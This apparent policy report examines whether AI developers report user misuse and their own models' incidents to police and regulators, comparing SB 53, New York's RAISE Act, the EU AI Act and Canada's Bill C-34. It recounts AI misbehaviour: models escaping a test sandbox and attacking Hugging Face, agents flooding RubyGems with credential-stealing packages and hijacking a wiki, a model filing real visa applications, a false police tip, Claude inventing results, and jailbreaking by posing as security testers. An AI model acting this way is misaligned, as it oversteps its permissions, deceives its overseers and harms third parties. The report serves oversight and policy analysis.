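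OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp. Some of the scammers' conversations appeared to refer to workers being detained and trying to escape. If workers were held by force, the case is much closer to physical harm than ordinary fraud is, but OpenAI did not say whether it had reported the possible detention separately.

Google inferred from the style of the criminals' code that they had used an AI model, and it warned the software's maker much as a security company would. Google doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini, so the warning wasn't a report about a customer. When people misuse Gemini, Google says it disables their accounts.

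### Why developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they publish reports to help others defend themselves. This is plausible, because criminals move between services and no single company sees everything they do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that one person may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. But a report published two months after an attack is too late to stop it. Private tips, like the one from WhatsApp, work faster, so public reports are mainly useful for showing other companies what kind of behaviour to look for.

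A threat report can also improve a company's reputation. It is embarrassing that criminals used the product, but the report shows that the company is watching for them. In its November report, Anthropic argued that the abilities that helped the hackers also make Claude crucial for defence, and added that its own investigators had used Claude extensively. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) notes that the company had found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. The reports are more than advertising, though, and the November one is partly a self-report, because Anthropic also admitted in it that the hackers had fooled Claude by posing as security testers.

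Publication can bring political influence too. On 26 November 2025, less than two weeks after Anthropic's espionage report came out, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, appeared before two of the committee's subcommittees in December. The espionage report was the starting point for their questions about AI, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. This doesn't prove that Anthropic published the report to gain influence, but other developers will have noticed the result.

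A developer may also have a commercial interest in the subject of a report. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert Chinese campaign against the construction of data centres in the United States. OpenAI needs those data centres, so although its account may be entirely accurate, it had more reason to publicise that campaign than one unrelated to its business.

Publishing a threat report puts little burden on an AI developer because the developer chooses the case, the timing and the wording. The developer gives up much of that control by referring a case to the police. Detectives may ask for more records, and a defence lawyer may later ask what the model replied.

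### What the police would need

Police need to know who a suspect is to make an arrest, but threat reports mostly identify suspects by code names. Anthropic, for example, used the name GTG-2002 for an extortionist who used its model. A useful referral would include the name on the account, payment details, the IP addresses used to log in and the relevant conversations. A developer should give these details to investigators in a confidential report rather than publish them, because the suspect may be innocent, and publication would give a guilty suspect time to destroy evidence.

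Anthropic knows more about some suspects than a code name. Its September 2026 report published the aliases of a French-speaking hacker whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. It also described two members of another group as computer students at a university in Hunan, China, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a security company. Those details might let a colleague recognise that student, but they would not be enough to charge anyone.

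The name on an account may not be the hacker's. Many of the hackers in the 2026 report used stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The registered customer in such a case is another victim, so a developer that sent the police only the account details would point them to the wrong person.

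A published report can still help the police a little, because they learn from it that the developer holds records they can request. But OpenAI will release user data to a government only through valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). A detective investigating a theft would first have to recognise the case from an anonymous description, possibly months later, and then obtain the right legal order.

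The developers may have given names to the police privately. "Relevant authorities" could mean the FBI, a national cyber agency or a foreign police force, and each would use a report differently. When the suspects work for a foreign government and are unlikely to be arrested, a cyber agency that can warn other targets may be the better recipient, while the police matter more for a criminal who sells stolen data.

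American law may also make it easier to share technical indicators than conversations, which the Stored Communications Act may protect. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies privacy and liability protection for sharing data about cyber threats. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Representative Shri Thanedar warned that the 2015 law would expire in January 2026 and asked for a ten-year extension. A company relying on that law would have good reason to share lists of internet addresses but be more careful with a customer's messages.

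### A missing count

OpenAI publishes several figures that could pass for a count of cybercrime referrals, but none of them is one.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 40 networks from February 2024 to October 2025 | Operations that OpenAI disrupted and reported publicly, including propaganda |
| 309 government requests in the second half of 2025 | Demands that came from the authorities, for any type of crime |
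| 794 government requests in the first half of 2026 | The same |
| More than 200 referrals from July to September 2026 | Users referred over violence |

The first figure comes from OpenAI investigator Nimmo and his colleagues (2025). The total for late 2025 is the sum of three categories that OpenAI lists separately. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account information, 62 of 75 requests for content and one of ten emergency requests. The number of requests then more than doubled in six months, perhaps because more police forces had learned that chatbot records are useful. The totals don't show how many requests concerned hacking or fraud.

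European law has not filled the gap. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists government orders, complaints about content, and the company's own moderation decisions as what it discloses under the Act. It does not list referrals to the police. The Act does impose a duty to report threats to life or safety, but that duty would not cover most of these hacking and fraud cases.

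The threat reports from Anthropic and Google contain no count of police referrals either. The reporting rate for hacking and fraud is therefore unknown, and even the number of referrals, which is public for violence, is unpublished.

Anthropic's descriptions of individual cases are only weak evidence of whether it reports misuse to the police. In its August 2025 summary, Anthropic said it had informed authorities about the extortionist and about North Koreans who used Claude to get jobs under false identities. For a criminal who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200, it mentioned only banning the account and alerting "our partners". Anthropic may have told the police about the seller too, without mentioning it.

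### Telling the victims

A developer can sometimes discover a break-in before the victim does. When a hacker uses a model to search a company's network, the developer's records may show the company's name, the systems the hacker reached and the data taken. Spies try to stay hidden, so the organisations in the November case might have learned of the intrusion only from Anthropic. Anthropic has not disclosed how many of the roughly 30 it told, or whether any of them already knew.

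Once a credible notice of this kind makes a European company aware of a personal data breach it had missed, the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline starts.

A notice from the developer, even one that contains no threat, also makes silence riskier for a company that already knew about the incident. The company in the earlier example kept quiet at a 20% chance of discovery because reporting would have cost it $2 million. If the notice raises that chance to 40%, because people outside the company now know, silence costs $2.4 million on average, which is more than reporting.

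Extortionists already use reporting duties as leverage. Anthropic published a simulated ransom note, based on files from the real operation, that includes a threat to inform regulators and mentions violations of data breach laws. That threat is much weaker against a victim that has already reported the breach.

Deciding whom to notify gets harder when one break-in leads to many others. The 2026 report describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic said it had engaged authorities, industry partners and victims over the group's attacks, but did not say whether the victims included those 200 customers. If Anthropic warned only the provider, the customers would have to rely on the provider to tell them, and it has its own reasons to keep quiet.

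Developers also have to check their evidence before they warn anyone. Anthropic found that during the espionage campaign Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example when it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A break-in reported by a model may therefore never have happened, and a mistaken warning could lead a company's staff to search for an intruder who never got in.

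Fraud victims are individuals, and an early warning could stop them from sending money. In a romance scam that OpenAI described in February 2026, scammers used ChatGPT to write status reports that identified each victim and estimated how much to take in a final payment. OpenAI banned the accounts and wrote in general terms about working with authorities, but did not mention warning the victims.

Contacting the victims directly might not have worked. Another network in the same report posed as lawyers and FBI officials who could recover money lost to earlier scams. Someone who has just dealt with a fake FBI agent has good reason to distrust an unexpected message from an AI company. A bank or messaging service that the victim already uses could probably give a more convincing warning, if the developer passed on the details in time.

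### Cases the public never sees

Everything known about these cases comes from examples that developers chose to publish. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 report that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity. Someone who uses a chatbot to write fake invoices is unlikely to appear in a threat report, even if such fraud is far more common than espionage.

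This selection can make developers look much more willing to contact the authorities than they are. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 users for hacking or fraud in a year and refers 20 of them to the police. It then publishes ten of these cases, including eight that it referred. Readers would see a referral in 80% of the published cases, but the developer referred only 2% of the users it banned.

The opposite bias is also possible. Investigators may ask a developer to keep quiet while they look for a suspect, so some of the most serious referrals may never appear in a report.

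Developers' reports also leave out misuse they haven't detected. OpenAI started investigating the Cambodian network only after a tip from WhatsApp, and Anthropic discovered many of the North Korean accounts through other people's public reporting. Criminals who run a model on their own computers leave no conversations for a developer to check. Even a complete count of bans and referrals would measure only how developers treat the misuse they detect, which may be a small part of the total.

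## What AI laws require developers to report

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the European Union's AI Act mostly require AI developers to file self-reports about what a model has done, rather than customer reports about what a user is planning. None of these new laws contains a general duty to tell the police about a dangerous user.

### Triggers, deadlines and penalties

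The California duties are in the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU column combines the AI Act with its code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily sign to show how they comply with the Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
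|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | Deciding, or reasonably believing, that such an incident has occurred | Awareness that one of the most capable general-purpose models was involved in a serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | "Without undue delay" in the Act; between two and 15 days in the code |
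| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour report | New office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
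| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Confidential and exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* describes the New York penalties, and PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* describes the confidentiality rules. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the New York law, as IRMI explains, so a victim can't sue a developer under it for failing to report.

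California lawmakers cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before they passed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The bill defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
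- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

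New York's law and a similar one passed by Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds require harm that has already happened. A government would usually know about a disaster of that size without a report from the developer.

New York's reporting period starts earlier than California's. If engineers find records on a Monday suggesting that a model has disabled its own monitoring in a dangerous way, New York's 72 hours could start that day. In California, the company could argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended three weeks later, and then take another 15 days. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the "reasonable belief" wording as one of the points that New York's legislators won back from the governor,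 who had proposed following California.

The EU code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must report if it has reason to suspect that its model contributed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused to. The AI Act separately requires incident reports for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but a general chatbot isn't normally counted as high-risk.

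### A planned shooting, an extortion and a theft

Three cases show how little these reporting requirements concern misuse. In the first, a user tells a chatbot that he plans to shoot people at his workplace. In the second, a criminal uses a model to steal companies' data and demand money, as an extortionist did with Claude in 2025. In the third, hackers steal a model's weights, but nobody has been hurt.

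| | California and New York | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Planned shooting | No report | No report of the plan; report to the AI Office within ten days if someone dies and the model may have contributed |
| Extortion | No report | Probably a report to the AI Office within five days |
| Stolen weights | No report unless the theft results in death or injury | Report to the AI Office within five days |

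SB 53's 24-hour rule would not require a developer to report the gunman to the police. The rule mentions law enforcement and an imminent risk of death, but it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a person planning to use an ordinary gun doesn't fit any of the four kinds. Even a massacre with more than 50 victims wouldn't qualify unless the model had acted without human oversight or evaded control, and the chatbot in this case only talked.

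In Europe, the developer might have to report the plan to the police under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, if a chatbot counts as a hosting service. The AI Act requires no report until the harm occurs. The developer must then tell the AI Office that its own model may have contributed to a death, which is much more awkward than warning the police about a customer.

The extortion falls outside the American laws because a human directed it and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. If all 17 known target organisations had paid the highest reported demand of $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. The victims' other losses could easily exceed the ransoms, but they would have to be more than 100 times as large to reach the threshold. The EU code covers cyberattacks in which a model played a part and sets no minimum financial loss, but a developer could dispute whether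 a particular break-in was serious enough.

The theft of model weights is perhaps the strangest gap in these laws. Under SB 53, a developer would not have to tell California that a foreign intelligence agency had copied the most capable model in the world unless somebody got hurt. The EU code expressly lists the theft of weights as a breach to report, but the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention it, so a company that hasn't signed the code has more freedom not to report a theft.

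Other AI companies might learn of a theft before any government does. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to share information about unauthorised access to frontier models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). How they use the agreement in practice is unclear.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report their employer, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk or is violating the act. A reviewer who believed that the company should have told the police about a would-be gunman would have to look to other laws for protection.

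### Canada's bill would count police referrals

Canada's Bill C-34 deals directly with users who threaten violence. The government introduced it on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Its duties would take effect only by cabinet order. The provisions described here come from the first-reading text of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026).

Section 51 sets out what a chatbot's operator must do when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves. If a man types that he will stab a colleague tomorrow, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct him to a crisis service where he can speak to a human being at that moment. The operator doesn't have to read the conversation, warn the colleague or call the police.

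Section 58 of the bill requires each operator to give a digital safety plan to a new Digital Safety Commission. Under section 58(1)(f), the plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. Under section 58(1)(g), an operator that has notified the police must also give the number of notifications, the name of each agency and the circumstances.

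The words "if any" let an operator comply by stating that it has no criteria. An operator can also have criteria, never use them, and still comply. The bill as introduced therefore makes police referrals visible but doesn't require them.

The public would see less than the commission would, because the published plan must leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything else about it that could prejudice a criminal investigation. Those rules would usually still allow the plan to include the total number of notifications, which would be an improvement on the single quarterly figure that OpenAI has chosen to publish.

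The operator would not have to state in the plan how many threatening users it examined and decided not to report, so nobody could calculate what share it referred. A company that made 40 notifications might have examined 50 users or 5,000.

Publishing the total could still change behaviour. An operator that reports zero while a similar rival reports 200 will have to explain the difference to journalists and, after an attack, to a court. Publication could also push operators to keep the number low if customers see a high one as evidence of surveillance.

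Parliament might not need another law to create a real duty. Section 52 requires operators to take any measures that regulations prescribe for when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. A regulation under that section could perhaps require operators to call the police, although an operator would probably challenge it in court.

### Proposals for a duty to report threats

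Heather Van Dort, a staff member of the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology*, notes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that American law never requires a provider to disclose a credible threat. Van Dort proposes requiring providers to send a tipline the content that their software flags as a serious threat, much as they send child abuse material to NCMEC. Experts would then decide which cases should go to the police.

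This would take the hardest decision away from a company that has its own reputation and legal costs to think about. The police would also get warnings from one source instead of several, and a body that saw every developer's cases could learn which kinds of talk tend to precede an attack.

The main objection is that penalties would lead companies to watch their users more closely and report too much. This is more likely if the law also punishes a company for missing a threat it should have noticed, as the rule for American banks does. A duty to search could also conflict with the Fourth Amendment.

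The penalty matters so much because fear of fines could greatly increase the number of conversations developers flag. Suppose their software flags 20,000 conversations a quarter, of which 200 deserve a call to the police. If an expert needs 15 minutes to review each flagged conversation, the tipline needs 5,000 hours of work a quarter, or about ten full-time employees. It could cope easily, and the main harm would be to privacy, since an outside body would read 19,800 conversations that never needed to leave the company. But if developers loosened the software's criteria until it flagged two million conversations a quarter, the tipline would need about 1,000 employees, and real threats would be much harder to find.

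A legislature could limit the number of reports by requiring one only after a human reviewer at the company has judged the threat credible. That would protect more users' privacy, but the company would again decide which threats to report.

Van Dort expects companies to adapt fairly easily because many already face a similar duty in Europe. But the largest platforms sent only 82 direct reports in Germany in 2024, which makes that doubtful. Van Dort is more cautious about Tumbler Ridge, and accepts that a duty to report might not resolve a case where the threat is not clearly credible and imminent.

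American chatbot laws have focused on suicide rather than violence against others. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and, from July 2027, to report the number of referrals to the state each year. It does not require them to tell the police about threats to other people. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers the reporting of serious incidents, according to RadarFirst. Here, "serious incidents" refers more to failures of AI systems than to crimes by their users.

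### When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested how a developer behaves when its own model does something that would be a crime if a person did it. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models, without being told to, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates of the attack and its detection come from *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien.

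| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | The models begin their escape from the test environment |
| 11–13 July | They attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent attacked it |
| 18 or 19 July | OpenAI finds evidence of the escape |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the models also used accounts on four other services |
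| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 38-page technical report |

OpenAI (2026) says it worked with Hugging Face, informed the maker of the software the models had exploited, and notified the owners of other services the models had used. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The spokesperson's statement doesn't name the agencies or give a date.

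SB 53 does not seem to have required any of this. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The New York law was not yet in force.

Nobody died or was injured, so only the rule about deceptive models could apply. SB 53 excludes an evaluation from that rule only if it was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They think the requirement of a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to meet, since the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

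Europe had a stronger claim to a report, because OpenAI had signed the code and a cyberattack by its models looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's July statements don't mention the AI Office. The European Commission had no power to impose fines for a missing report until August.

Shorter deadlines would have made no difference. If OpenAI discovered the escape on 18 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 21 July, the EU code's five-day deadline on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 2 August. OpenAI disclosed the escape publicly on 21 July, in time for all three. The longer delay was the nine or ten days before OpenAI noticed the escape, which a deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten.

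A legally required report might have contained less than OpenAI volunteered. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The date would have been new information, since neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack by 24 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). But OpenAI's 38-page report, described in MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026), went far beyond the short description the law requires. OpenAI prepared it with the security company CrowdStrike and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

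### Was it a fair test of self-reporting?

OpenAI's openness is weak evidence of what a developer would do when nobody outside has noticed anything, because the victim had already gone public. Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack, and OpenAI must have expected that somebody might trace it. The chance of discovery was high, so under the earlier cost rule even a company that cared only about money had good reason to confess.

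Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026 come closer to such a test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. However, the Hugging Face attack had already drawn attention to such failures, and Anthropic might have acted differently without that attention.

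The false tip also shows that prompt reporting depends on how soon a developer notices the incident. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed it in late September, and the police department heard about it in early October. Police criticised the delay of roughly two months, but most of it passed before Anthropic noticed the tip.

By late July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping its restrictions, according to KQED. As with data breaches, outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no such incidents, failed to notice them, or kept them private.

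### What a candid report can cost

Investigators who want to prevent another accident need to know what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer points out that the same facts would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor build a case.

SB 53 only partly protects developers that report incidents. It keeps incident reports out of public records requests, but California's attorney general, who enforces the law, may send them to the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. Officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 has no safe harbour like the one CIRCIA gives attacked companies.

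The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models.

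The two companies that had been most open about their models' escapes were also facing subpoenas. They are two of the largest developers, and the agency said people at other AI companies had received demands for testimony, so the subpoenas don't show that the FTC was punishing them for their openness. But even if the FTC never intended a connection, a company lawyer will notice one when deciding whether to disclose the next incident.

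A safe harbour could reduce this fear, but it would have to be narrow. If a developer could protect every embarrassing fact by putting it in a report, victims would find it harder to win compensation. An AI law could avoid this as CIRCIA does, by protecting the report but not the underlying records.

Arnold and Llerena suggest another way to reduce the burden of reporting, which is to let companies combine and anonymise reports of less urgent incidents. A regulator could then learn how often models escape their restrictions without learning which company had the most incidents. This would work poorly for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where officials need the details and the victim already knows its attacker.

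### Pressure for broader reporting

*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked for a stronger law. In its newsletter, OpenAI called for a requirement to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and for better cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Such a rule would address the slow detection in July. It would also cost OpenAI less than it might cost a rival, because OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring. The newsletter's summary of the proposals does not mention reporting dangerous users to the police.

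In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a broader bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both that bill and SB 53, told KQED in July that SB 53 was still strong. By September he was calling the veto of the earlier bill a mistake.

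In October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Hoefer reports that three federal agencies then published voluntary practices with a much broader trigger, called a "control incident". This occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify. The guidance also covers near-misses, which matter because a safeguard that repeatedly comes close to failing may eventually fail.

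These federal practices are still about self-reports. Under the guidance, a hostile user steering the model does not count as the main cause of a control incident. A hacker who uses a chatbot to extort hospitals is giving it instructions, so any report from the developer would have to go through the task force's separate process for hacks and other incidents.

There is little evidence yet of how many reports the laws have produced. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents, but doesn't give the number of reports received. SB 53 requires annual summaries, without company names, from 2027, and New York's summaries are due from 2028.

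Outsiders can check compliance with some other parts of SB 53, because the law requires developers to publish the relevant documents. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could not have noticed a missing incident report, because those reports are confidential. California's first summary could therefore show zero incidents because nothing serious happened, because the definition excluded what did happen, or because a developer did not report an incident.

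## Where the comparison with cyber incidents holds and where it fails

A hacked company and an AI developer with a dangerous user both have information that could help the police, and both may be worse off for sharing it. Their positions differ in most other respects.

| | Hacked company | AI developer with a dangerous user |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | The company, and often its customers | Somebody else, and often nobody yet |
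| Whose failure the report reveals | The company's | Mainly the user's, but also the model's if it helped |
| How silence comes to light | Criminals leak the data, or an insider talks | The user attacks someone, and police, lawyers or staff bring out the records |
| How certain the crime is | Fairly certain once someone notices it | Often doubtful, because the evidence is talk |
| What the firm owes the person it reports | Nothing | The privacy it has promised |
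| How many firms a duty would cover | About 316,000 under the proposed American rule | A handful of frontier developers |
| What police can do with the report | Look for a culprit who is usually anonymous and may be abroad | Visit or arrest someone the developer can often identify |

### Pressures that carry over

Fear of being sued discourages reporting well beyond cybersecurity. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine American industries, including aviation and healthcare, and found that people and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of lawsuits. An AI developer has similar reason to worry about a police referral, because the transcript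 contains its own model's replies.

Fear of publicity probably matters more to a frontier developer than to the small firms that dominate the British surveys. A frontier developer is more like the listed American companies that did not tell investors about their worst cyberattacks.

Unclear triggers also make it easier for firms to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari on American breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report breaches in which thieves also stole the encryption key. States that closed this loophole then received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, perhaps because companies started protecting their keys better.

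OpenAI's reporting in Europe fits the same pattern. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. But the chance of discovery also differed, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack, while the RubyGems incident came to light later. Two incidents are too few to separate these explanations.

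In a third case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts. OpenAI has filed a report with the EU, but the European Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident before or after the researchers exposed it.

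It is hard to prove what an AI developer knew, just as it is with a hacked company. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University was planning before his attack in April 2025. In a wrongful death suit against Google, a father alleges that the chatbot Gemini encouraged his son to take his own life. Lior (2026) notes in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that the son's account was allegedly flagged 38 times in five weeks without Google restricting it. A court may have to decide whether those flags count as knowledge if nobody at Google read them. OpenAI would find it harder to claim ignorance over Tumbler Ridge, because its staff read the conversations.

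Doubts about the police apply less to AI misuse than to hacking. Police can do more with a developer's report than with most reports of hacking because it often includes a name, and such reports led to arrests in Florida and Brazil. The *Tarasoff* case does give some basis for doubt. The doctors notified campus police orally and in writing, but officers found the patient rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from Tatiana Tarasoff. He later killed her.

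### Reporting someone else, before anything has happened

A hacked company may hope that the police will recover its money or stop the attackers from returning. An AI developer usually has no such loss to recover. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two Claude conversations that Anthropic reported to the police within six weeks. In one, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened Anthropic's own chief executive, so the company, unusually, had a victim's reason to call the police. The other case, in Florida, is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic does when strangers are at risk.

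Developers also have to judge what people intend. Lior notes that even trained psychotherapists struggle to predict violence. He adds that Tarasoff's killer had named her, whereas violent talk online often has no identifiable target. A developer can be much surer about hacking, because its records may show the break-in as it happens. Hacking done with a chatbot is therefore more like an ordinary cyber incident than a threat is, although the developer is still reporting somebody else's crime.

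*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to handle plans that have no date. A developer would normally call the police only about an imminent risk to an identifiable person, place or group. It could make an exception if the user had taken concrete steps, such as obtaining a weapon or scouting a location, and a human reviewer had confirmed both the intent and a realistic chance of carrying out the plan. This would catch some plotters whom a strict imminence test would miss, but not those who don't tell the AI about their preparations.

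### What a developer owes its users

Unlike a company that reports a hacker, a developer that reports a user may be breaking a promise to the person it reports, and users can't easily find out what it has promised. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Someone who read only OpenAI's safety notice would think the company refers users only over risks of harm to others, but its privacy policy also allows it to share information with governments to protect property. None of the six companies published the specific facts that decide a referral. Five promise to tell users about government requests for their data, but none says it tells users about referrals it makes itself. These findings concern what the companies publish, and their practice may be better or worse.

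Lior argues that the weaker confidentiality of chatbots supports more reporting. Therapists owe patients much stricter confidentiality than AI companies owe users, yet 29 American states require therapists to warn or protect people whom a patient threatens, and another 17 permit it. Confidentiality is therefore a better argument for a high reporting threshold than for never calling the police. People who fear a police visit may stop talking about violent thoughts to anyone, though the evidence for this is indirect. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that fewer people read privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance.

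They also propose that a judge review a referred conversation before prosecutors use it to punish the user for the conversation itself. The police could still use the conversation to prevent an attack, and the normal rules would apply to its use as evidence of other crimes. The review would cover a case like the Florida woman's, in which the charge rests on what she typed to Claude. Reviewers might also be more willing to refer doubtful cases if mistaken referrals did less damage.

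### Records and witnesses

A developer's decision not to report a user usually stays secret if the user never attacks anyone. After an attack, that decision is much harder to hide than a data breach. Police may find the chatbot account on the attacker's phone, and a court can order the developer to produce the conversation, the software's flag and the reviewer's decision. Employees who disagreed with the decision may also talk to journalists, as whistleblowers reportedly did after Tumbler Ridge.

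Both sources could become less useful. Wei and Heim note that firms afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. A developer could, for example, tell its reviewers to record their decisions but not their reasons. Employees may be less useful as a source because their protection is limited. According to the San Francisco Public Press, late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed both who qualifies as a protected whistleblower and which problems they can safely report.

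### Few developers, many conversations

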